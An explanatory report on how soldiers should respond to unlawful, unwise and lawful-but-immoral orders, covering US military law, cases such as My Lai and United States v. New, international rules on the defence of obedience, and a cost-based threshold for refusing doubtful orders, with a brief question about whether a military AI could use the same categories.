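# Unlawful, Unwise and Lawful-but-Immoral Orders: How Soldiers Should Respond, and Whether a Military AI Could Use the Same Categories

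## The three kinds of questionable order and the response taught for each

Armed forces expect their members to obey orders and can put them on trial for refusing, but they also teach that nobody should carry out certain orders, such as an order to murder. American officers learn, in pieces, a rough three-part rule for questionable orders. They refuse an unlawful order. If an order is lawful but seems unwise, meaning that they expect it to fail or to lose more than it gains, they advise against it and then obey. If they judge a lawful order immoral, their options are objection, which means openly telling a superior that the order is wrong, or exit, which means leaving the task or the service. The graded scheme is this report's name for the three-part rule.

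Unlawful orders, the first of the three kinds, became a subject of national debate in November 2025, when six members of Congress posted a video urging military and intelligence personnel to disobey illegal orders. President Trump accused them of "seditious conspiracy", an accusation Maurer (2026) rejects in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*. The debate was about how to recognise an unlawful order and how to respond to one. It hardly touched lawful orders that are unwise or immoral, although Maurer, who has advised commanders on the law, thinks that orders unlawful on their face are rare.

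### What an order is, and why armies insist on obedience

Two American legal texts come up constantly in this subject. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, a federal statute in force since 1951, defines offences for members of the armed forces. The Manual for Courts-Martial governs military trials and explains the Code's offences, and the president issues its rules by executive order. The preamble to the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Manual for Courts-Martial, United States* (2023) lists the purposes of military law, starting with promoting justice and helping to maintain good order and discipline, followed by efficiency and national security.

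The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who advise troops, reprints the Manual's 2024 text on what counts as an order. For the offence of disobeying a superior officer, an order is a specific mandate to do or not to do a specific act. "Obey the law" and "do your duty" are too general to qualify. An order can take any form the recipient can understand, whether spoken or written. The recipient must comply at once unless the order indicates otherwise, explicitly or by implication.

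It can be hard to tell an order from a remark, especially near the top of the chain of command. The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, often sends the Pentagon "guidance". A former judge of the highest American military court explains in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* (2020) that this guidance is an order if it comes from the president and directs the performance of a military duty, but only a suggestion if it comes from the staff alone. Officials began writing "cabinet memos" to record which directions were the president's. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, two scholars of civil-military relations, add in a 2021 article that under President Trump people had to keep repeating that "a tweet is not an order". The National Defense University reprints their article in a course reader for senior officers.

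The case for obeying orders promptly begins with how units depend on one another. A company that stops to debate whether to advance exposes the companies on either side, whose commanders cannot know it has stopped. The military lawyer William Winthrop, whom Just Security's judge quotes, called obedience "the vital principle of military life". Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a philosopher of military ethics whose book *On Obedience* Maurer cites, describes the usual worry that disobedience weakens cohesion and makes behaviour in combat unpredictable. The penalties for disobedience reflect these concerns. The U.S. Code's *Art. 90. Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024) allows a court-martial, a military trial, to impose death for wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command in time of war. At other times the maximum is a dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay and five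 years' confinement.

This severity is part of a bargain. No army could function if each private had to work out the legality of every weapon and mission, so, on the judge's account, the chain of command undertakes to have its orders reviewed for legality before they reach the people who carry them out. Judge advocates, the military lawyers who advise commanders, do much of that work, and a subordinate may ask them whether an order is lawful. About 4,600 were in uniform in 2020. The bargain works only if the review is sound, and a soldier at the bottom of the chain has little means of checking that it was done.

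Where soldiers serve an elected government, civilian control gives them a second reason to obey. American operational orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to commanders in the field. In Feaver and Kohn's account, officers are agents whose ultimate principal is the electorate. Civilians have what this literature repeatedly calls "a right to be wrong". They get to decide because voters chose them and can remove them, whether or not they know more about war than the generals do.

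That reason would hold even if disobedience did no harm on the battlefield. Jim Golby, who reviewed Shanks Kaurin's book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience*, points out that the people who receive orders often hold more coercive power than the people who give them. A president cannot physically compel an army, so civilian control depends on the army's willingness to treat civilian authority as legitimate. An officer who obeys only when persuaded weakens that willingness. Disobedience can also defeat one purpose of obedience without defeating the other. A lieutenant who departs from the letter of an order because the enemy has moved may still serve its military purpose, but a general who sets aside a president's policy undermines civilian control, even if the decision is shrewd.

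Neither reason makes obedience unlimited. Enlisted members swear first to support and defend the Constitution, and then to obey the orders of the president and the officers above them, according to regulations and the Uniform Code. The officer's oath contains no promise to obey orders.

### Three standards and three people with the last word

An order is unlawful if it requires a crime, breaks other binding law, or exceeds the authority of the person giving it. The other two kinds of questionable order are lawful orders that the recipient considers either unwise or immoral.

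| Kind of order | Standard that applies | Response taught | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Law | Refuse | A court | Shoot a prisoner |
| Unwise | Military prudence | Advise against it, then obey | The commander | Attack uphill at noon without support |
| Lawful but immoral | Morality | Object, or leave the task or the service | The recipient's conscience | Evict families from a building the army may requisition |

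Suppose a sergeant orders a private to shoot a captured enemy who is sitting, disarmed, under guard. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in a passage that The Orders Project reproduces, treats an order to kill defenceless people who have submitted and are under effective physical control as clearly illegal, and members of the armed forces must refuse it. Killing prisoners of war is a grave breach of the Third Geneva Convention, and all American service members learn in training that it is a crime, according to *Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024), a post on a military justice blog. The sergeant may have a military reason, perhaps that the patrol is short of people and guarding the man ties one of them down, but the law makes no exception for it. If the private refuses and the army prosecutes, a military judge will rule on whether the order was lawful, but the private has to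 decide whether to obey long before then.

An order can be unwise but lawful. For example, a captain is ordered to take a ridge at noon, across open ground, with no artillery. The captain expects heavy losses and thinks the ridge could be taken at dusk with far fewer. Armies may lawfully order soldiers to take terrible risks, and *If a soldier is faced with an order they think is unjust*, a teaching card on military ethics, says that a member of the armed forces is normally expected to obey a legal order "even if it is suicidal". So the captain tells the colonel about the expected losses and proposes waiting until dusk. If the colonel still wants the ridge taken at noon, the company attacks at noon. This is partly because the colonel may know something the captain does not, for instance that the attack will hold the enemy in place while another battalion moves behind them. But the captain's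 duty to obey does not depend on the colonel being right, because someone has to decide when competent people disagree, and the colonel is responsible for the result.

Suppose an army needs quarters and the law allows it to requisition a block of flats. A lieutenant receives an order to clear out the families living there. A judge advocate would confirm that the order is lawful, and it may also be tactically sound, since the building is dry and commands the road. The lieutenant still thinks it wrong to turn children out in winter for the army's convenience. Legal advice and tactical arguments won't answer this objection, because the lieutenant already accepts that the order is lawful and tactically sound. Under the scheme, the lieutenant can tell the superior that the order is immoral, then perhaps ask for another assignment, and finally leave the service. *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled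 Resignation in the US Military* (Steven Katz, 2020) gives the Army's part in detaining thousands of Japanese-Americans during the Second World War as an example of lawful but morally objectionable conduct.

"The last word" means something slightly different in each row of the table. A judge's ruling settles whether the private committed an offence, and the colonel's decision settles what the company does at noon. The lieutenant, guided by conscience, decides only what he or she is prepared to do and to suffer for; the eviction order stands, and someone else will probably carry it out. Under the Manual, the dictates of "conscience, religion, or personal philosophy" cannot excuse disobedience of an otherwise lawful order, so a lieutenant who simply refuses has committed an offence, however good the reasons. Feaver and Kohn defend this rule by arguing that personal moral standards are subjective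 and vary from one officer to the next. Other writers think that an officer must sometimes refuse on ethical grounds even so.

Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019) divide questionable orders differently in *What Discord Follows*. They take it as agreed that officers must resist manifestly illegal orders, which a person of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal. They sort the rest into orders that would defeat the mission, orders that are immoral, and orders that seem to the officer to harm the political order or the national interest. The first and third groups both fall largely under "unwise" in the graded scheme. The researchers have good reason to separate these groups, since they are far less troubled by a lieutenant who improvises to achieve the commander's purpose than by a general who resists a policy. The graded scheme is coarser, but it has the advantage that each kind of order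 goes with a different response.

### Where the scheme comes from

Of the three responses, refusing unlawful orders has the most authority behind it, because it rests on law. The Uniform Code punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, and the Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Other countries teach something similar. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching page warns personnel that the service conditions them to obey but can hold them accountable for obeying a "manifestly unlawful" order, and it directs them to legal officers for help.

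The law requires soldiers to obey unwise orders, since an order does not become unlawful by being foolish, but the duty to give candid advice beforehand comes mostly from the theory and custom of civil-military relations. The fullest short statement of the rule is War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter by eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post. The signatories hold that the military must help civilian leaders to frame "wise and ethical directives", that civilians should give officers ample opportunity to voice their doubts, and that officers must then carry out legal orders "the wisdom of which they doubt". CNAS's *Let’s Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military* (2022), a commentary from a Washington think tank, called it the first time so distinguished a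 group had spoken collectively on the subject. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the profession's leaders believe, but it is not a regulation, and all thirteen had left office when they signed it.

The response to lawful but immoral orders is the least settled of the three and is discussed mainly in classrooms. The ethics course summarised in the U.S. Naval Academy's *Is Obedience a Virtue* teaches future officers that they must disobey unlawful orders, but leaves them to decide whether obeying an order of doubtful "legality or moral probity" amounts to blind obedience. Katz finds no American custom of senior officers disobeying or resigning in protest over lawful but immoral orders. Army doctrine, in a passage that Maurer quotes, instructs soldiers to disobey "an unlawful or immoral order", which is hard to reconcile with the Manual's rule that conscience does not excuse disobedience.

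No official American text appears to set out all three responses together. The closest is the National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions*, a single page of questions for generals and admirals that covers illegal, unwise and immoral orders in turn. It says the system has "clear guidance" on illegal orders, asks what processes senior officers can use for unwise ones, and asks whether they have any recourse when orders are immoral, "e.g., resign? Quietly or in protest?" The graded scheme is thus a reconstruction from statute, professional custom and teaching practice. An officer who relies on it is on much firmer ground when refusing to shoot a prisoner than when deciding what to do about the families in the flats.

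Every part of the scheme also assumes a human recipient who can stand trial, argue with a colonel and resign a commission. Could a machine that receives orders use the same scheme?

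## How to tell whether an order is unlawful, and what refusing it involves

If a soldier refuses an order as unlawful, a military judge may later decide whether it was. Most of the criteria the judge will use are in the Manual for Courts-Martial, in its explanations of Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code. Article 90 punishes wilfully disobeying a superior officer, and Article 92 punishes failing to obey an order or regulation. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Current Publications* page lists the Manual's 2024 edition as current, with amendments the president signed in December 2024.

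Article 90 applies when a subordinate deliberately disobeys an order that an officer gave them personally. Article 92 covers nearly everything else, from regulations that bind a whole command to the instructions of a sentry, who need not outrank the person instructed. Its penalties are lighter. In the text that The Orders Project reprints, breaking a general order carries up to two years' confinement and disobeying some other lawful order up to six months, each with a punitive discharge. A soldier can be guilty of breaking a general regulation they had never heard of, provided the service published it properly.

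### Four tests of lawfulness

The person giving the order must have authority to give it. An officer's authority can come from law, regulation, the custom of the service or a higher order, but not from rank alone. A soldier who used a military dog to frighten detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appealed his conviction, arguing that he was following orders. The court found no evidence of such an order, and added that it would have been unlawful anyway because it would not have come from a competent authority.

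An order can also be illegal because it rests on an illegal regulation, even if it looks proper to the person who receives it. In the 1950s, for example, a secretary of the Army issued a regulation to control the review of soldiers' manuscripts, and part of it was illegal because it violated a Defense Department directive.

The order must also relate to military duty. The Manual defines this broadly as including whatever is reasonably necessary to accomplish a mission or to protect the "morale, discipline, and usefulness" of a command. An order whose only purpose is someone's private benefit fails this test. Courts have upheld an order for cooks to shower before work and an order for a Marine with narcolepsy not to drive his own car. They have rejected an order to report private finances while on leave and an order not to drink alcohol before the age of 21. Courts have also ruled differently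 on similar orders. In 1988 one court found an order "not to write any checks" much too broad to be valid, but in 2000 another upheld an order "not to write any more checks".

A general order is also unlawful under Article 92 if it is contrary to the Constitution, the laws of the United States or the lawful orders of a superior. Federal statutes forbid, for example, using the Army to enforce the law without express authority from the Constitution or Congress, and keeping troops at a polling place except to repel armed enemies. The Manual's wording of this rule does not mention treaties, but treaties such as the Geneva Conventions are part of what the Constitution calls the supreme law of the land.

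Finally, the order must not conflict with the statutory or constitutional rights of the person who receives it. A commander may forbid an accused soldier to approach an alleged victim. But in 1964 a court held that an order not to contact witnesses about the charges was unlawful, because it interfered with the soldier's right to prepare a defence.

Of these tests, only higher law covers the people who will suffer the consequences of an order, such as prisoners or villagers, and it is the test a soldier without legal training is least able to apply. The others concern the officer who gives the order, the needs of the service and the rights of the subordinate. Maurer gives the example of a drone operator ordered by the chain of command to fire on a suspected drug boat. The order serves a military mission and does not infringe the operator's own rights, so nothing in the Manual's account of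 Article 90 marks it as unlawful.

### The inference of lawfulness

In practice, soldiers seldom work through the tests, because the law allows them to assume an order is lawful. Under the Manual, an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and subordinates disobey it at their own peril. The Law of War Manual adds that subordinates need not screen their superiors' orders for questionable points of law. The Manual excludes "patently illegal" orders from the inference, such as an order to commit a crime. Courts still rely on this wording, as the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals did in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

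Michael New, an Army medic based in Germany, was punished for refusing an order he argued was unlawful. In 1995 his battalion was about to join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia, and its commanders ordered the soldiers to wear UN insignia and a blue beret. New came to formation without them and, two hours later, turned down a second chance to comply. He argued that the insignia broke the Army's uniform regulations and that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misrepresented it to Congress and had not followed the statute on American participation in UN operations. A court-martial sentenced New to a bad-conduct discharge, and in 2001 the highest military court upheld the conviction.

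The court put the burden of showing illegality on the soldier. It also held that the military judge, not the panel of service members that decides guilt, determines whether an order was lawful. One judge, who agreed with the result, objected that New's guilt had depended almost entirely on that question. New's sincere reading of the law was no defence. The court declined to rule on the deployment because it regarded the use of troops abroad as a political question for the president and Congress.

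Later challenges to deployments have failed in the same way. *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (Ford, 2017) describes two. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The judge would not let him present that argument, and the Army eventually discharged him under other than honourable conditions. Captain Nathan Smith had similar doubts about the campaign against Islamic State, but he deployed to Kuwait as ordered and sued from there. He also lost his case.

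A soldier who thinks a whole war is unlawful can therefore expect to lose in an American military court, however good the argument. But someone ordered to commit a particular crime within that war is in a much stronger position. A concurring judge in New's case stressed that military judges may not use the political-question doctrine to avoid ruling on such an order.

### The defence of having obeyed

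Lawfulness works differently when a soldier is on trial for carrying out an order. Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) makes obedience to orders a defence to any offence, unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In these trials, the panel helps decide whether the defence applies, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

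A soldier who carries out an unlawful order thus has a complete defence if they honestly and reasonably believed it was lawful, but a soldier who refuses a lawful order is guilty even if they honestly and reasonably believed it was unlawful. This difference serves the military's need for prompt obedience, especially when orders are dangerous. But it also gives a soldier who thinks only about the chance of conviction a reason to obey unless the order is plainly unlawful.

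The best-known clear-cut case is the trial of Lieutenant William Calley. On 16 March 1968 Calley's platoon entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai, where intelligence reports had predicted a veteran enemy battalion and no civilians. According to the military appeals court's opinion in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (Quinn, 1973), the platoon met no fire and found only unarmed people who did not resist. Calley and a private, Paul Meadlo, shot a group of 30 to 40 villagers and then fired into a ditch that held, by Meadlo's estimate, another 75 to 100. Calley testified that the company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill every living thing, and had told him over the radio to "waste" the villagers. Medina denied giving either order.

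The trial judge decided the legality of the supposed order himself, instructing the panel that any order to kill unresisting people in the custody of American troops was illegal as a matter of law. The panel had to decide whether Medina gave such an order and, if so, whether Calley knew it was illegal or an ordinary person would have known. The judge accepted that military effectiveness depends on obedience, but he said a soldier is "a reasoning agent" who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". The panel convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to confinement for life. The commanding general of Fort Benning cut the term to twenty years, as the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975) records.

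On appeal, Calley's lawyers asked for a more forgiving test, under which the defence would fail only if the illegality were plain to a person of "the commonest understanding". They argued that the existing test was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary sense, who might face the death penalty for disobeying in wartime and equally serious punishment for obeying. Quinn agreed that we can't expect soldiers in combat to make fine legal judgments. But he thought the choice of test made no difference in this case, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that killing these people was forbidden.

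Chief Judge Darden dissented in *United States v. Calley*. He considered the ordinary-sense test "too strict in a combat environment", partly because it can punish people trained not to challenge their superiors. Another judge, in a separate opinion, thought a new test might have merit but would have left it to the legislature. The Manual still uses the ordinary-sense wording. Darden's concern is fair, since armies train people to obey and then judge them for obeying. But My Lai is a poor example of it, because two enlisted men at the ditch refused to help.

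### Three legal zones

Taken together, the rules for those who refuse and those who obey divide orders into three zones.

| Kind of order | Example | What happens to a soldier who obeys | What happens to a soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Wear UN insignia | No offence, because a lawful order justifies the act | Guilty of disobedience, even after an honest mistake about the law |
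| Unlawful, but not obviously so | Detain a civilian under a power the commander does not have | Excused, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful | Not guilty if the judge agrees that the order was unlawful, but the soldier must overcome the inference that it was lawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Shoot unresisting prisoners | Guilty of the crime the order required | Not guilty, and the law required the refusal |

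When an order is unlawful but not obviously so, a soldier is generally free to refuse it but has no duty to do so. In a 1995 case, the highest military court limited the duty to disobey to crimes so clearly beyond a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". For violations of the law of war, the Law of War Manual also requires service members to refuse orders they know to be illegal, even if the illegality would not be clear to others.

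Two soldiers who receive the same order can therefore be in different positions because of what they know. At Abu Ghraib, as Ford explains, the commander of American forces in Iraq had approved the use of dogs, sleep deprivation and extreme temperatures in interrogation, none of which the Army's field manual permitted. A soldier passing through might have relied on the commander's approval. But the Army expected soldiers assigned to guard and question detainees to know the field manual. Pleading ignorance of the rules would mean admitting that they had neglected to learn them, which is itself dereliction of duty.

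The excuse of having obeyed an order also applies only in criminal law. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a naval captain named Little personally owed damages to the owner of a Danish ship. He had captured the ship on the president's orders, but Congress had implicitly forbidden such captures.

### What makes illegality manifest

The legal scholar Mark Osiel, whose book *Obeying Orders* Maurer quotes, describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that would be criminal whatever the tactical circumstances. The recipient does not need to weigh the situation, because the gravity of the act, the irregular way the order arrives and the clarity of the prohibition make the illegality obvious. An order to shoot a prisoner is manifestly unlawful, but the legality of an order to bomb an arms depot near a school depends on how many civilians are likely to die and how much the depot matters. Ford holds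 that subordinates must carry out such a strike if the commander's judgement is reasonable, even if they would have judged differently.

The most famous image of manifest illegality, the black flag, comes from an Israeli court. In 1956, shortly before the Sinai campaign, Israel imposed a curfew on Arab villages at such short notice that people working in the fields did not know of it. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that Israeli troops killed 49 residents of the village of Kafr Qasim, including women and children, as they came home. Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that a manifestly illegal order must "wave like a black flag", as a warning that the act is forbidden. He meant an illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", not a merely formal one. A Ynetnews op-ed, *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*, borrows this description in discussing a later controversy. According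 to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), the trial established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law.

Halevy relied on how an order would strike a decent observer, and the American test relies on what an ordinary person would know. The two tests give the same result for a massacre of unarmed villagers. Osiel complains that prosecutors bring only the easiest cases, so courts rarely have to decide where manifest illegality ends. Soldiers can learn from Calley and Kafr Qasim that some orders are clearly unlawful, but very little about orders whose lawfulness sensible people might dispute. Revulsion is also an uncertain guide, since it may be weak when the harm is distant or done through paperwork.

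Governments have also disagreed about whether obedience should ever excuse a war crime. In 1921 a German court convicted two naval lieutenants who had obeyed an order to fire on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and found that the order's illegality was "universally known to everybody". The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out the defence and allowed orders to count only towards a lighter sentence. The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, brought back a narrow version. Under Article 33, the defence applies only if the person had a legal obligation to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defence mainly for war crimes.

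Some scholars, including Antonio Cassese and Paola Gaeta, have argued that Article 33 is more lenient than customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from the consistent practice of states. *Obeying Restraints* (2011), which reviews the dispute, argues for a full defence for soldiers whose mistake about the order was reasonable. On that view, the defence should not cover a soldier who never thought about the order.

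Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, compares Italy's present rules with the repealed Article 40 of its peacetime military penal code. Service members now have a duty to review the orders they receive. If they think an order does not conform to the law, they must tell the superior why, and must then carry it out if the superior confirms it. But if the order is manifestly directed against the institutions of the state, or carrying it out would manifestly be a crime, they must not carry it out and must inform their superiors as soon as possible.

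Italian subordinates must speak up about a questionable order, while American subordinates may stay silent. The Italian rule gives the superior a chance to correct an honest mistake before anyone acts on it. It does less to protect the victim of an order that is unlawful but not obviously so, because once the superior insists, the subordinate must obey even if he was right about the law.

### Would a definition help?

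Maurer wants Congress to put the American rules in one place. He points out that neither the Uniform Code, the services' regulations nor the Manual exactly defines an unlawful order. He also notes that the Code punishes soldiers for disobeying a lawful order but does not make it an offence to obey an unlawful one. The court-martial convicted Calley of murder, and obeying Medina would not have been a further crime. This gap matters most when an order is unlawful for a reason other than requiring a crime, such as exceeding the officer's authority. Soldiers who carry out such an order may have committed no offence, even if they knew it was unlawful.

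Maurer's draft Article 90a would make an order unlawful if it met any one of five conditions:

1. It directs a crime, or a violation of any other federal law, treaty or state law.
2. It conflicts with the recipient's statutory or constitutional rights.
3. It is beyond the authority of the person giving it.
4. It is contrary to the Constitution, including the division of powers between the branches of government.
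5. It is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to accomplish a valid military purpose.

Other amendments would make it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give an unlawful order. They would also make neglecting the duty to disobey such orders punishable under Article 92, which already covers neglect of other duties. The inference that an order is lawful would remain, but a subordinate could no longer base it solely on the superior's rank, how routine the task is or trust in the superior's judgement.

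Eugene Fidell, an editor of The Orders Project's handbook, had rejected this kind of reform in a 2020 article that Maurer quotes. Fidell thought the law was "probably as clear as it can be", given how unpredictable military operations are and how many people can give orders, though he admitted that it was tempting to ask Congress or the executive to clarify it. He argued that every judge advocate has training in the subject, and that a soldier with serious doubts should ask one unless the order demands immediate action.

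Fidell is right that a definition would not remove the hard cases. Maurer's five conditions mostly collect language already in the Manual and the case law. Knowing that an order is unlawful if it violates the Constitution would not have enabled Michael New to tell whether the order he received did. But a statute could help a sergeant who has no lawyer available and has never seen the precedents. Maurer's point about the missing offence holds whether or not the definition is useful.

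The draft creates its own problem by defining unlawful orders broadly and making soldiers punishable if they fail in their duty to disobey them. Suppose a commander orders a convoy to exceed a state's speed limit for no good reason. The order would seem unlawful under the first condition, and a driver who knew the limit and obeyed could face a charge of dereliction. Limiting the new duty to orders that require a serious crime would avoid this but leave much of the gap open. Maurer does not expect President Trump to sign such a law.

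### How to refuse

Once a soldier has decided that an order is unlawful, how he refuses it matters. At My Lai, Private James Dursi and Specialist Robert Maples refused openly. Dursi would not join in when Calley ordered him to shoot the people in the ditch, and Maples would not give Calley his machine gun. If Dursi had pretended that his rifle was jammed, or had fired over the villagers' heads, Calley would have had no reason to think that anyone found the order criminal. A soldier who hides his refusal also has trouble claiming later that he refused, because it will look like incompetence or neglect.

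If an order requires immediate action, a soldier who says no and makes no move to comply has legally disobeyed it. But if the action is due later, announcing an intention to disobey does not count as disobedience. A soldier who is told in the evening to do something unlawful the next morning can therefore say at once that they will not do it, which gives the superior a night to withdraw the order.

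A soldier should refuse only the unlawful part of an order. Suppose a lieutenant tells a squad to search a house, detain the men inside and shoot any who will not talk. The squad must refuse to shoot the men but still has to search the house and guard them. Courts are unlikely to excuse people who use one bad or impossible instruction as a reason to do nothing. The Orders Project cites a case in which a service member with two conflicting orders obeyed neither and stayed in bed, and the conflict was no defence.

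Sometimes a subordinate can avoid the unlawful part of an order by reading it differently. The Law of War Manual warns against reading orders as implicit permission to violate the law of war, so a vague order to "deal with" some prisoners should not be taken as an order to kill them. The Orders Project's checklist for lawyers stretches this idea to cover a leader who is ordered to shoot protesters in the legs and instead tells subordinates to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law". This may well prevent bloodshed, but the original order can't be read that way, so the leader is concealing a refusal unless he or she also tells the superior about the change.

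Refusing does not by itself protect the victims, because the superior can turn to somebody else. Ford describes a first sergeant in Iraq who had four prisoners taken to a canal and told his men to shoot them in revenge for dead comrades. Some refused, but others did the killing. This is one reason to report an unlawful order. Ford says soldiers at Abu Ghraib would have had to report any order to commit the abuse there. Soldiers can report to a more senior commander or, if the chain of command is itself the problem, to an inspector general or a member of Congress. Federal law protects service members who use those last two channels from reprisals.

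Refusing and reporting an order does not give a soldier the right to take over the mission. Captain Lawrence Rockwood, who served in Haiti in 1994, feared for the inmates of the National Penitentiary and complained to an inspector general when his command put its own security ahead of an inspection. He then went to inspect the prison himself. A court-martial convicted him, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 1999. Refusing as a group carries a further risk, because soldiers who refuse orders together to override lawful military authority commit mutiny, which is punishable by death. A squad that jointly refuses to shoot a prisoner is not overriding lawful authority, but members of a squad that is wrong about the law may face a much graver charge than a soldier who makes the same mistake alone.

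## What to do when an order's legality is in doubt

Doubt arises over orders that may be unlawful but are not manifestly so, unlike an order to shoot a prisoner. Suppose a captain radios a lieutenant to burn a grain store at the edge of a village before nightfall. The captain believes the grain feeds a militia, but the lieutenant, who is at the store, suspects it feeds the village. The law of war lets an army destroy food that sustains only enemy fighters, but not food that civilians need to survive. The lieutenant does not know who depends on the grain and has three hours to find out.

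### The steps between obeying and refusing

The Orders Project's one-page guide, *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025), first advises service members to get a clear order, preferably in writing, and confirm who it came from. The quickest way to clarify an order is to repeat it back as understood: "You want me to burn the whole store, including the part the families draw from?" This takes ten seconds on the radio and may tell the captain something he didn't know. It will settle some doubtful orders, because the captain meant something narrower or had bad information.

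Asking for the order in writing is harder. A written order records what was ordered and who ordered it, and a superior who has to sign it may reconsider. Officials near the top of the chain of command have time to write orders down, but a captain in a moving vehicle may not, and may take the request as an accusation. Often the most a lieutenant can get is a text message.

The next step is to get legal advice. The Orders Project suggests military defence counsel or a legal assistance office, and also mentions inspectors general and chaplains. The captain's judge advocate is better placed to change the captain's mind but works for the command, while defence counsel can advise the lieutenant in confidence. The Orders Project, which Whistleblower Aid now manages, also refers service members to outside lawyers. A referral starts with an email and an intake review, which may suit a soldier with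 orders to deploy next month but is too slow to help at the grain store.

*Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020), a post on a Duke University site, objects that service members might misunderstand an offer of outside "second opinions" on their orders. For instance, they might take a civilian lawyer's doubts as permission to disobey, when only a military judge's ruling would protect them.

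If the captain insists, the lieutenant can go to the next superior, the battalion commander, who can cancel the order, unlike a lawyer or chaplain. But reaching the commander takes time, and the captain will probably resent the appeal. If the order originally came from the battalion commander, the lieutenant can only ask the commander to reconsider it.

None of these steps gives a soldier more time to comply. The Orders Project tells service members to assume that they must comply immediately unless told otherwise, and adds, "Do not delay compliance while seeking clarification". It also advises them to avoid statements of refusal unless the order is clearly illegal. This is sound advice for avoiding a court-martial, and it works well enough for an order to report for guard duty, since a lawyer's answer the next day can still put most things right. But it works badly when the result can't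 be undone, because clarification is no use to the lieutenant after the grain has burned. It would be better for the lieutenant to ask the captain whether the burning can wait until six, to allow time to find out who eats the grain. If the captain agrees, the lieutenant can wait without disobeying.

If the captain says no, the lieutenant has to decide. The guide recommends that someone who feels compelled to comply do only what the order requires, record who gave it and who witnessed it, and see an independent lawyer afterwards. These measures help the lieutenant more than the village. Keeping notes is also risky, because obedience is no defence for a soldier who knew an order was unlawful. A diary entry reading "this is illegal" could help convict the lieutenant. A record of the question asked and the answer received is much safer.

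### How much doubt is enough to refuse

The lieutenant can make two mistakes, and they differ in cost. Let *p* be the chance that the order is unlawful, *H* the harm of wrongful compliance (carrying out an order that was in fact unlawful) and *D* the harm of wrongful refusal (refusing one that was in fact lawful). Obeying has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is the better choice when

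*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a militia's grain unburned does 1 unit of harm and destroying a village's winter food does 9. The lieutenant should then refuse if the chance that the order is illegal exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, he should refuse even though the order is probably lawful.

The lieutenant can use the same numbers to decide how much delay to accept in order to ask a question. If asking settles whether the order is lawful, it removes the risk of a mistake. Asking is therefore justified when the delay does less harm than the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*D*.

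| Chance the order is unlawful | Expected cost of obeying | Expected cost of refusing | Better choice without asking | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 | Obey | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.80 | Refuse | 0.80 |
| 60% | 5.40 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.40 |

The limit is highest at the threshold, where obeying and refusing look equally bad. With these stakes, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance that the order is unlawful, well below even odds. If the harm from waiting an hour is 0.5, the question is worth asking at 10 or 20 per cent, but the lieutenant should simply obey at 2 per cent and refuse at 60 per cent.

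No one at a grain store can tell an 8 per cent chance from a 12 per cent chance, so the formula is a guide to how each consideration affects the decision, not a calculation to do in the field. It also assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If the captain would send another platoon two times out of three, refusing prevents, on average, only a third of *H*, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Some people will find that adjustment repugnant because it treats other people's willingness to do wrong as a reason to do wrong oneself. The formula does not apply when an order is manifestly unlawful, because the law then requires refusal however much it would harm the mission.

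### Why soldiers will obey at higher levels of doubt

The inference of lawfulness is partly a claim about *p*. Most orders are lawful, and lawyers have reviewed many of the dangerous ones, so a soldier with no specific information about an order should start with a low estimate of *p*.

The rule also affects the soldier's own risk of punishment, since the law is harsher on an honest mistake in refusing than on one in obeying. Suppose the punishment for wrongful refusal counts as 1 for the lieutenant, and the risk of punishment for wrongful compliance, discounted by the likely success of the defence of obedience, counts as 0.25. A lieutenant thinking only of punishment would then refuse only if the probability that the order was unlawful exceeded 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. Between 10 and 80 per cent, obeying is safer for the lieutenant but worse in expectation for everyone taken together,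 because the lieutenant's legal risk does not include the villagers' hunger.

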